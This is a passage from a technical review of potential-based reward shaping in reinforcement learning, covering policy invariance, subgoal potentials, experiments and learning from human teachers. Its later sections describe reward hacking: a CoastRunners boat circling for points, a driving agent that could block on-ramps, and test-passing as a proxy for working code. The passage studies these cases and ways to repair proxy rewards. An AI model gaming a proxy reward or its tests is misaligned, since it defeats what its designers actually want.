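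When an attempt ends because time runs out, Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko, also sets the potential to zero in the learner's last state, even if that state has its ordinary potential in other attempts. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at the time limit and accept a small error. Their attempts last up to 324 moves with γ = 0.99, so the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. Keeping the ordinary potential makes sense if the limit only interrupts training and the learner values the last state as though the attempt had continued. If the limit is part of the task, the potential should be zero at the limit.

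When final potentials are set to zero and the other potentials are negative, any ending, even a disastrous one, gives the learner a large positive shaping reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained learners to cross a grid with a strip of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt with a task reward of 0. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava halfway across earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

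Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the learner dies or reaches the goal, so entering the lava is never the best choice. But policy invariance does not guarantee safety while the learner is still exploring. This potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training, when the learner had not yet learned that the lava was a bad choice.

### Testing a table of rewards

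Someone may have a table of the extra reward for every possible move without having started from a potential function, and may want to know whether one could have produced it.

Without discounting, Parr's test is to add up the rewards around each loop and check that every total is zero. The plain bonus of 3 fails because the rewards on a round trip between positions 1 and 2 add up to 3.

Checking loops is not always enough, though. In the corridor with the side passage from position 1 to the goal, a table might give 10 for each step right into position 3, take away 10 for each step left out of it, and give nothing for moves between positions 3 and 4 or into the goal. Every loop then totals zero, including those that enter position 3 from the left and return the same way. But from position 1 to the goal, the corridor route earns 10 and the side passage earns nothing. Checking loops does not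 detect this difference because the learner cannot come back from the goal. The full test is therefore that any two paths between the same two states must have equal totals. If a table passes, its potentials can be found by giving one state any number, then following the moves outwards and adding the reward for each move.

With discounting, a loop's total does not have to be zero, so the test needs a different form. A loop of n moves from s₀ with discounted total C is consistent with a potential only if

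Φ(s₀) = −C / (1 − γⁿ)

Each loop through a state thus gives a value for that state's potential, and all loops through the state must give the same value. With the plain bonus of 3 and γ = 0.9, the round trip from position 1 to position 2 and back totals 3, which gives Φ(1) = −15.8. The longer trip to position 3 and back totals 5.7, which gives Φ(1) = −16.6. The values differ, so no potential function produces this bonus. In the repaired corridor, both trips give Φ(1) = −12.

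In Jenner and colleagues' version of the discounted test, a table comes from a bounded potential exactly when all infinite paths from the same state s have the same discounted total, −Φ(s). Because it is impossible to check every infinite path, they also give a local check that compares the discounted totals of pairs of two-move paths with the same start and end. They compare this check to the curl of a vector field in physics.

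Any difference means that no potential function exists. Finding no differences proves that one exists if, after any two moves out of the same state, the learner can reach a common state with one more move each. The corridor fails this condition at position 4, because stepping into the goal and stepping back to position 3 cannot lead to a common state after one more move each. Longer paths therefore need checking there as well.

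## Building a potential from subgoals, and how much it speeds learning

The theorem holds for any potential function, including one that steers the learner into a dead end, so the designer still has to find one that helps. Ng and colleagues suggested setting each state's potential to an estimate of the return the learner can still expect from there.

Klassen shows how Ng and colleagues built a potential for a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move gives a reward of −1 and goes the intended way with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. A learner that heads for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per move. Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result, so a position 16 squares from the goal has a potential of −20.

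### Turning subgoals into a potential

Distance is a poor guide when the learner has other things to do on the way. In a harder version of the grid, it has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. A learner that stands next to the goal without any flags still has nearly the whole trip ahead of it. Ng and colleagues therefore based the potential on the flags:

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)t

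Here n is the number of subgoals reached and t is the estimated number of steps for the whole trip. The trip has five legs, one to each flag and one to the goal. After n flags, 5 − n legs remain, and the 0.5 is there because the learner is, on average, halfway through the current leg. The table shows the potential for t = 40, with no discounting and legs of equal length.

| Flags collected | Steps still to go | Potential | Shaping reward at the end of the leg |
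|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 33 | −36 | 8 |
| 1 | 32 to 25 | −28 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 to 17 | −20 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 to 9 | −12 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 to 1 | −4 | 4 |

Reaching each flag gives a shaping reward of 8. Reaching the goal gives 4, because its potential is 0 and the last increase in potential is half as large as the others.

The learner collects 36 in shaping rewards on every finished trip, even if the rules let it skip flags. If it skips flags 3 and 4, its potential goes straight from −20 to 0 and it receives 20 at the goal, the same total it would have received for the two flags and the goal separately. With a plain bonus of 8 per flag, it would lose 16 by skipping them.

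As with once-only bonuses, the state has to record which flags the learner has already collected. Without that record, the square beside flag 1 would be the same state before and after the learner picks up the flag, even though the best move changes. The potential there would also have to stay the same, so it couldn't reflect progress. Because the flags come in a fixed order, the record is just n, the number collected, and the learner in effect has five copies of the grid to learn about. If it could collect the four flags in any order, it would need 16 copies.

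In Ng and colleagues' experiments, this potential sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate sped it up further. Bahrpeyma's review describes a theory by Laud and DeJong that helps explain such gains. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. The flags cut this horizon from about 40 steps to about 8. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

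But the flag potential is constant within a leg, so it gives no guidance there. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, used planning to provide that guidance. Their learner estimates the return it would collect on the way from each state to a nearby subgoal, and how much discounting would reduce the rewards after that subgoal. It computes a value for each subgoal from the values of neighbouring subgoals, then a value for each ordinary state from the subgoals near it, and uses these values as the potential. In the flag grid, a square three moves short of flag 1 would have a potential of −3 − 32 = −35, which is its true value, instead of −36.

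Lo and colleagues tested the method in FourRooms, a small grid with four rooms joined by hallways, using the hallways and the goal as subgoals. They compared it with plain Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. With a reward only at the goal, one episode of the simplest form of Sarsa changed only the estimate for the last move. With the planned potential, the same episode changed the estimates for all the moves the learner made. Over many episodes, the learner reached the best policy much sooner with the planned potential. The learner started with its estimates between subgoals, so the comparison leaves out the experience needed to learn them. Very badly placed subgoals slowed learning.

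### Subgoals chosen by people

The designer need not be the one who picks the subgoals. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected them from participants and turned them into a potential with a simple rule:

Φ = η × (number of subgoals reached so far)

The number η sets the size of the bonus for each subgoal. Ten people, half of them graduate students in computer science, each marked two subgoals on a map of a four-room grid and two on a map of a pinball table, where the learner steers a ball around obstacles. For the third task, five people without a computing background watched a robot arm fail to pick up a box and carry it to a target. They were asked to "teach behavior like you would teach your child" and typed their instructions. All five named the same two subgoals: get the gripper to where it can grasp the box,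 then grasp it.

Okudo and Yamada compared these subgoals with randomly chosen ones, with no shaping, and with a "naive" potential that was η at a subgoal and zero elsewhere. The table shows the average time learners took to reach a given standard, measured in episodes for the first two tasks and in longer training rounds for the robot arm.

| Task and standard | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive potential |
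|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 50 steps to the goal | 36 | 38 | 54 | 376 |
| Pinball, 1,000 steps to the goal | 64 | 72 | 101 | 92 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

People's subgoals had the best average in each row, but the statistical tests don't fully support the abstract's claim that they outperformed all the alternatives. In the four-room grid, the only reliable differences were between the naive potential and the rest. In pinball, both people's subgoals and random ones beat no shaping at this standard, but did not differ reliably from each other. With the robot arm, people's subgoals beat random subgoals and the naive potential at 60% success, but their advantage over no shaping was not reliable.

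Random subgoals did well in tasks where a random state was likely to be useful. Okudo and Yamada estimate that 65% of random states in the four-room grid lie on a best route, compared with 20% in pinball and none in the robot task. Human knowledge therefore seems to matter most when useful intermediate states are rare, though the evidence comes from one task and five people who gave the same answer.

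Policy invariance guarantees little about learning speed, as the naive potential shows. It is a potential function, but it adds reward when the learner reaches a subgoal and subtracts it on the next move, whichever way the learner goes, so the learner gets no lasting credit for passing the subgoal. After 1,000 episodes in the four-room grid, learners with this potential still needed 552 steps on average, while those with people's subgoals needed 19.

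The participants supplied only the subgoals and their order. The researchers set the number of subgoals at two in both navigation tasks, because the best route through the four rooms passes through two hallways. They also decided how close to a subgoal counted as reaching it, turned the typed instructions into conditions on the robot's measurements, and gave every subgoal the same bonus.

The researchers chose η by trying several values in the navigation tasks, and learning was sensitive to the choice. A hundredth of the goal reward worked best in both tasks, and a value equal to the goal reward harmed learning in the four-room grid. Participants did not have to say how much a subgoal was worth, and none gave rewards while watching the learner.

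### A potential as a head start

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same and helps by changing the learner's starting point. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning, adding potential-based rewards has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for every action in state s and leaving the rewards alone.

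The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and has estimates Q. The other receives only the task reward and starts with estimates Q′ = Q + Φ. After a move from s to s′ with task reward r, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error is

r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

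Replacing Q′ with Q + Φ turns the second expression into the first. Both learners therefore make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by Φ and the same argument applies to the next move. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between estimates, as nearly all common rules do.

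In the corridor with potentials of −12, −9, −6 and −3 and γ = 1, suppose the shaped learner starts with all estimates at zero and each update fully replaces the old estimate. If its first update at position 2 is for a step right, the estimate rises from 0 to −1 + 3 = 2. The unshaped learner's estimate for the same step rises from −9 to −1 − 6 = −7, also a rise of 2.

A shaped learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random, makes at most one wrong move at each of positions 2, 3 and 4. It reaches the goal within ten moves on its first attempt. The potential removes most of the wait for a first success because the learner can learn to move right rather than left before it first receives the reward of 100.

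Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a table of states should fill in the initial estimates instead of using shaping rewards. The result extends to Sarsa and related methods that update each estimate from the next one, but it assumes a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko point out that if the potential changes during training, shaping still preserves the best policy but is no longer equivalent to setting the initial estimates. A neural network has no separate entry for each state to fill in, and every update can change its estimates for other states, so shaping rewards are a practical way to supply knowledge that the designer cannot write directly into the estimates.

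The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Suppose the task reward is zero until the goal and γ = 0.99. If all estimates start at −1, the estimate for the first action tried in a state rises to −0.99, so a learner that picks the highest estimate tries the same action again. If they start at 1, that estimate falls to 0.99 and the learner tries something else. Wiewiora notes that when estimates start below their true values, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When they start above their true values and moves are predictable, it grows only polynomially. A potential that is too low can therefore cause the slower learning even if the designer chose sensible initial estimates.

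### The ideal potential

The best potential in principle is V∗, the value of each state under an optimal policy. In the corridor, this gives potentials of 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. A step right then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, the final step earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and a step left earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is therefore zero.

When the potential is V∗, the average shaped reward for an action is Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is its advantage under the optimal policy. The learner no longer has to wait for distant consequences, since each immediate reward shows on average how much worse the action is than the best one. But a designer who knows V∗ has already solved the task, so the flag potential and the distance divided by 0.8 serve as rough substitutes.

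Even using V∗ as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried this in a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Learners whose estimates started at −1 or at 1 did not settle on the best route within 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero learned quickly but took longer to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as the best one. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solved this problem.

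Their explanation concerns the first update in each state. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only if the total reward for the move exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. A helpful potential should therefore put the total reward above this threshold for good moves and below it for bad ones. When Q₀ is 1, the reward for even the best moves is below the threshold, and when Q₀ is −1, the reward for many bad moves can exceed it.

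The designer can correct the mismatch by adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state, which adds (γ − 1)c to the reward for every move that doesn't end the attempt. Müller and Kudenko recommend

c = −Q₀ + r/(1 − γ)

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The first term cancels the initial estimate. The second is the return of a learner that never reaches the goal, so with r = −1 and γ = 0.95 the potentials fall by 20.

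The experiments used initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was at the goal, learners found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the initial estimate. When each step gave a reward of −1, again only the recommended constant helped, but some runs learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. Lowering all the non-final potentials by 20 adds 20 to the value of every ending, including running out of time, and some learners kept returning to a place where time had once run out.

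The correction also helped a neural network learn Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step gave a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. Of the constants tested, only the recommended one and zero led to reliable solutions, and the recommended one gave the best policies.

### Learners that gain little

The head start matters to a learner that updates each state's value estimate from the next state's. Other methods learn from the whole return at the end of an episode. REINFORCE, the simplest of these, makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping changes the return after state s from G to G − Φ(s), whichever action the learner took in s.

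*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a short proof that such a shift doesn't change the average update. REINFORCE multiplies the return by the gradient of log π(a | s), the direction that makes action a more likely. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own actions because their probabilities always sum to 1. Any part of the return that depends only on the state therefore adds nothing to the average update. A good potential can still make individual updates less noisy, but many of these methods already subtract an estimate of the state's value for that purpose.

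Whole returns also hide partial progress. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only task reward is at the goal and final potentials are zero, all failed attempts from the same start have the same return. In the flag grid without step costs, a failed attempt would total 36 whether it ended after three flags or none. The paper considers giving up the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy in exchange for a more lasting push towards the goal.

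*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) reaches a related result for learners that usually take the action that looks best and sometimes take a random one. It measures how hard a task is to explore using only the returns of policies, which shaping doesn't change under the paper's conditions. The analysis therefore suggests that shaping makes this kind of exploration no more efficient, which the paper notes may seem surprising because shaping often works in practice. But an analysis based only on returns cannot account for the benefit of better initial estimates.

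PPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments below, falls between the two kinds of method because it combines observed rewards over many steps with a learned estimate of each state's value, called the critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has already learned V − Φ, the shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose critic has learned V. So shaping helps only while the critic is still inaccurate, or if V − Φ is easier to learn than V.

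*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) found no reliable improvement from giving PPO the ideal potential in a financial simulation. Wong and Campajola trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game with a known mathematical solution, so they could use the exact optimal value as Φ. The average payoff rose by 1.57, with an interval from −5.00 to 8.14. One possible reason is that noise from random client orders, over the 5,000 steps in each trading period, hid the small effect of each action.

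### Measured gains in grids and robots

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments show how much the choice of potential matters. A barrier of lava or wall, with one gap, separated the learner from the goal, and the learner could see only a 7×7 or 5×5 square of cells. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest open path, using ten PPO runs per condition. The table gives the average success rate over all of training.

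| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 56% | 45% | 84% |
| Lava, 5×5 | 44% | 45% | 79% |
| Wall, 7×7 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Wall, 5×5 | 94% | 82% | 65% |

In the lava task, learners without shaping soon stopped dying but often failed to find the gap. The shortest-path potential, which leads through the gap, helped with both views, although the result for the larger view was barely statistically significant. The straight-line potential, which ignores the barrier, gave no clear benefit. Computing the shortest path requires a map, so the shortest-path potential also contained much more information about the task.

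Shaping could help only a little in the wall task, where unshaped learners already did well. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential reliably slowed learning. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while the other seven ended with success rates of 94% to 100%. In the failed runs, running out of time brought more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the potential to reverse this, but two of ten new runs still failed. The cause is unknown, and shifting the potential evidently does not always prevent failure.

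In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found that the main benefit of potential-based shaping was ease of design. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a set height and moving its legs symmetrically. They gave these rewards either directly at every step or as differences of potentials. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but the variance between its ten runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no shaping.

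Performance also depended far less on the weight of each extra reward when the rewards were potential-based than when they were direct. The researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its chosen value. With direct rewards, the robot ran with its body at a height of 0.596 metres, close to the specified 0.60. With potential-based rewards, the height was 0.639 metres and the robot scored slightly higher on the main rewards. The specified height was only the designers' guess, and the potential let the learner depart from it.

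Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it. Without that factor, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, so this result is not a strict test of the theorem.

### Potentials from vision-language models

Models that interpret images and text can now supply the estimate of progress. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave such a model pairs of images from a robot's training, along with a one-sentence description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a second network to give higher scores to the images the model chose, and used its output, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.9, as the potential. The upper limit keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

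The test covered seven simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. In five of them, the potential sped up learning compared with the goal reward alone. In the button task it also beat a detailed reward written by people, although only 59.4% of the model's judgments were correct in a separate check. Guessing would score about 50%. On the tasks of opening a drawer and a door, accuracy was no better than chance and the potential helped only slightly.

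Policy invariance makes such poor judgments usable. When the researchers added scores from a similar method directly to the goal reward, without taking differences, the scores helped about as much in two tasks but interfered with learning in the button task and two kitchen tasks. A direct reward can make it worthwhile for the agent to stay in a state whose image the model wrongly scores higher than others.

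*Subgoals as Compass* (2026) turns a few labelled images of subgoals into a continuous reward for progress. In DoorKey, the grid task with a key and a locked door, PPO learned better with this reward than with a score for resemblance to the final goal alone. Here too, the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the learner receives it as a difference of potentials.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains once accuracy reached about 60%. When every label was wrong, shaped learners did worse than unshaped ones at first but eventually overtook them. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential may make a learner explore more widely. Part of the benefit in the seven tasks may therefore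 have come from wider exploration rather than from guidance about which way to go.

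## The assumption that the main goal is known

Policy invariance is a relation between two rewards, R and R + F, so it has no meaning until someone supplies an R.

The standard theory assumes that a task reward R exists separately from any guidance, that the learner receives it during training, and that it reflects what the designer wants. The proof of policy invariance doesn't need the third assumption, because the algebra works for any task reward. But the result is only useful if the best policy for R is worth preserving.

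### Four situations with a human teacher

Let H stand for the rewards that a teacher gives. How much of the theorem survives depends on how H relates to R.

Sometimes H is the only reward signal. A person watches a robot and presses one button for good moves and another for bad ones, and the robot learns to collect as much of this reward as it can. Bahrpeyma classes such methods as reward replacement. They include TAMER, a 2009 system that predicts a person's rewards and picks the action with the highest prediction. The theorem still holds with H in place of R, so a designer can add potential differences to H without changing which policies earn the most reward. But the theorem doesn't connect those policies to what the teacher wants. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes disappointing results when people train machines that maximize reward. The machines often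 unlearn what they were first taught, or acquire unintended behaviour that the trainers fail to detect. Policy invariance can't rule this out, because such a machine may still be maximizing H.

A teacher may also use one button for two purposes, giving a large reward when the robot finishes and small ones as encouragement along the way. The learner then receives only the sum of R and F. If the encouragement happens to be a potential difference, the theorem still applies, and the learner doesn't need to know which part is which. In the repaired corridor, for example, the combined rewards are enough to teach the learner to walk right. But an observer who sees only the totals can't confirm that the encouragement has the right form or score the finished policy by R. Separate buttons for success and encouragement would make both possible, provided that the teacher used them consistently.

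In other cases R is written down but is a poor proxy for what the designer wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a driving system that is rewarded for average speed as a proxy for smooth traffic, and could learn to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway go faster. The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the proxy, including any faults in that policy. If circling in the lagoon is the best way to score points in CoastRunners, it remains the best way after shaping, and a good potential would help the agent find the lagoon sooner.

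Finally, the teacher may change the goal during training, perhaps from the kitchen to the bedroom. The theorem then applies to each goal separately. A potential based on distance to the kitchen cannot change the best route to the bedroom, though it will probably slow the learner down. The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma gives the form that keeps the guarantee:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

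Here k counts the versions of the potential. The learner gains the new version's value when it arrives in a state and loses the same value when it leaves, so the sum still telescopes. Changing the goal is different because it raises the returns of some policies relative to others.

Many learners store past experience and reuse it, which makes a change of goal harder to handle. A program can recompute the stored rewards for the new goal if R is written down, but not if the rewards were a person's praise. Suppose a teacher gives a reward of 1 for each of 30 steps towards the kitchen, then changes the goal and gives −1 for each of the next 10. A learner that averages all 40 rewards still values a step towards the kitchen at 0.5. The learner also can't tell from the rewards alone why a teacher has stopped praising a step. The teacher may have a new goal, or may think the learner no longer needs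 encouragement.

### Why the teacher's rewards cannot reveal the goal

For any task reward R whatever,

H = R + (H − R)

The expression in brackets is what remains of the teacher's rewards after subtracting R, and we can always call that remainder guidance. Every possible main goal is therefore consistent with H, so we cannot tell from H alone which part is goal and which is guidance.

Suppose a house has a living room, a hall, a kitchen and a garden in a row, and a robot starts in the living room. A teacher gives the robot a reward of 1 when it steps into the hall and another 1 when it steps into the kitchen. Steps back earn nothing. The teacher then leaves, and the robot has to decide what to do next.

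| Possible goal | What the praise in the kitchen meant | Best next move |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the kitchen | The robot has succeeded | Stay |
| Bring a glass of water | It has reached a subgoal | Fill a glass and go back |
| Go to the garden | It has reached a subgoal | Keep walking |
| Get out of the living room | It is still out of the way | Anything but return to the living room |

If the garden is the goal, with a task reward of 10 on arrival, the rewards of 1 for entering the hall and the kitchen are both guidance. If the kitchen is the goal, with the same task reward, the guidance is 1 for entering the hall and 1 − 10 = −9 for entering the kitchen. We might reasonably exclude the second possibility, because it would be odd for a teacher to guide a robot by punishing success, but that requires an assumption about how people teach, which we can't infer from the rewards alone.

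Watching for longer doesn't help, because if the teacher stays and also praises the robot for entering the garden, the remainder H − R changes to match, whatever R is.

The ambiguity is harmless if the guidance is always a potential difference, because H and R then have the same best policies and the learner can maximize H without working out what R is. With this teacher, however, a robot that maximizes H would pace between the hall and the kitchen forever, since a step to the kitchen earns 1 and a step back carries no penalty. Pacing would defeat the first three goals in the table, and the fourth doesn't require it. So unless the teacher wants the robot to pace, the guidance is not a potential difference.

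### Which differences between rewards matter

A learner doesn't always need to know the exact reward, since different rewards can have the same best policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences are harmless in this sense. In a given environment, a reward R₂ has the same best actions as R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

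E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁. Ψ gives the optimal values under R₂. We can choose these values freely, as long as the best actions reach them and all other actions fall short. How far the others fall short doesn't matter.

In the corridor, we could replace the task reward with 0 for every step right, −1 for a step left from position 2 or 3, and −50 for a step left from position 4. With Ψ = 0 everywhere, this reward passes the test, so walking right is still best. Potential differences, positive scaling and redistribution among an action's outcomes also pass, but unlike this change, they preserve the order of all policies. With γ = 1, a step left from any of these positions lowers the total reward by 2 under the original reward. A learner that steps left on 5% of its visits to position 4 is therefore better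 under the original reward than one that steps left on 10% of its visits to position 2, but worse under the new reward. The change is harmless only to a learner that makes no mistakes.

A difference between two rewards matters to the best policy if it changes which actions are best in some state. This can depend on the environment. On the icy floor at position 2, for example, an adjustment averaged to zero for one chance of slipping but not for another. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose a learner infers a reward in a simulator from data that cannot distinguish between rewards with the same average for each action. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities are different in the real world, its average reward there could be anything. A difference that comes from a potential function, however, leaves the best policy unchanged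 whatever the outcome probabilities are.

If the environment stays the same, many kinds of data are enough to find a best policy, including the exact return of each attempt. People's choices between pairs of attempts are also enough, provided that people make mistakes in a known way. Perfect choices can be less informative because they show only which attempt is better. If people make more mistakes when two attempts are close in value, the error rate also shows how far apart the attempts are. For example, knowing that a glass of water is better than nothing and that a broken glass is worse isn't enough to decide whether a robot should try a risky grab.

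These results assume a known rule for how the data depend on the true reward. In the kitchen example, the rule connecting the teacher's praise to the goal is unknown, so the ambiguity is greater. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are unlikely to describe real people perfectly.

### A written reward as evidence

A learner can treat a proxy reward as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments where they test it. Its implications in other environments may be unintended.

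In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward function as written, it may drive straight through it.

In the model, w∗ stands for the weights that the true reward gives to features such as grass and lava, and w̃ stands for the weights Alice writes down. The probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to

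exp(β × the expected true reward of a robot that follows w̃ on the training map)

A larger β means more trust in her skill as a designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w∗, given the reward she wrote.

Suppose the weight on lava could be −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. No robot can touch lava on the training map, so Alice's choice leaves all three values equally likely. If the robot maximizes the average reward, it treats lava as having a weight of zero and drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, a weight of −10, so a detour that reduces the reward by 2 is worthwhile.

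*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives figures for a similar choice, using a method that infers rewards from demonstrations. One tile in a grid has an uncertain reward. When the learner plans using the average reward, the route across the tile is worth 8.0 and the route around it is worth 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the route across is worth 2.7, so the learner goes around.

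Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small maps with 5% lava. When the robot's features identified each type of terrain, it avoided lava reliably. It also coped with a test of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in a written reward. Two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for some cells, and the robot went to a target that both detected. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per cell and had no feature for lava, but it still avoided lava most of the time. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. When the classifier labelled lava as target, it misled a robot that took the written reward literally. Inverse reward design had a different difficulty, because it had to fit a weighted sum of the raw numbers to behaviour planned from the labels.

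A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that designers make random errors, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves, so the tests don't show how well the model describes real designers.

Asking the designer follow-up questions could reduce this excess caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the learner ask the designer to choose between reward functions. The learner picked the questions that would tell it most about the true reward. This did substantially better in new environments than interpreting a single written reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment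 and treats them all as evidence about one true reward.

### When the written reward already fails in training

Inverse reward design relies on the proxy working well in the environment where the designer tested it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that once we know the true reward, the proxy gives no further information about the environment. CoastRunners violates inverse reward design's assumption, because the boat went wrong in the same game that supplied its reward. A learner that assumed the game's points had been chosen to produce good behaviour there would take the circling as evidence that the designers wanted it.

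Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop the condition and ask people to help repair the proxy. They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction g. This is always possible because g is the difference between the two, as in H = R + (H − R). The identity doesn't determine g, so they learn it from comparisons. In each round, the learner trains on the current reward, and a person compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. A neural network then adjusts g to agree with the person's choices.

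Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the method favours small ones. Where the proxy already ranks two attempts correctly, the method keeps the correction, g, close to zero. Where the proxy ranks them wrongly, it lowers the reward of the worse attempt instead of raising the reward of the better one. This suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour, which the researchers consider the usual fault. The bias towards small corrections weakens over the rounds in case the proxy has a different fault.

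On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a computer model generated the comparisons from the true reward, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with people.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for no new feedback. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and train for the worst true reward that fits. With both rewards scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the true improvement over that policy is at least

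rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's, and χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the reference policy's. If r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. If the new policy gets the same proxy reward by behaving much less like the reference policy, with χ² = 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the true reward may go down.

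In five environments, this training gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. But someone has to choose r without seeing the true reward, and the bound doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of agreement, because adding a potential difference to a proxy can lower its correlation with the true reward without changing the best policy.

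### Tasks with a known goal

In many tasks the goal is known. The rules of chess define a win, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and the program that runs DoorKey records whether the learner has reached the goal. Most of the experiments in the previous sections used tasks like these, so the assumption was reasonable there. A person can help with such a task without replacing R, as Okudo and Yamada's participants did by choosing subgoals. The theorem then applies if the program turns the person's help into potential differences.

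Even so, a score can be exact without measuring what people want, as the points in CoastRunners were. Passing a set of tests is easy to check, but Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, counts it as a proxy for working code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods that repeatedly rewrite a reward function to improve a learner's results. In a small study with two people, some of the resulting policies scored highly on the benchmarks through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. The benchmark's measure of success was known in every case, but it left out things that people cared about.

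*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a proxy reward must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize, and that some natural simplifications of the true reward do not meet them. It suggests using learned rewards to aid training rather than to define the goal.

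## The assumption that subgoal rewards come from a potential, tested on human teachers

Experiments suggest that few people give rewards that match the differences in a potential. A program can compute the difference for every move a learner makes, but a person giving praise or treats has to rely on judgment.

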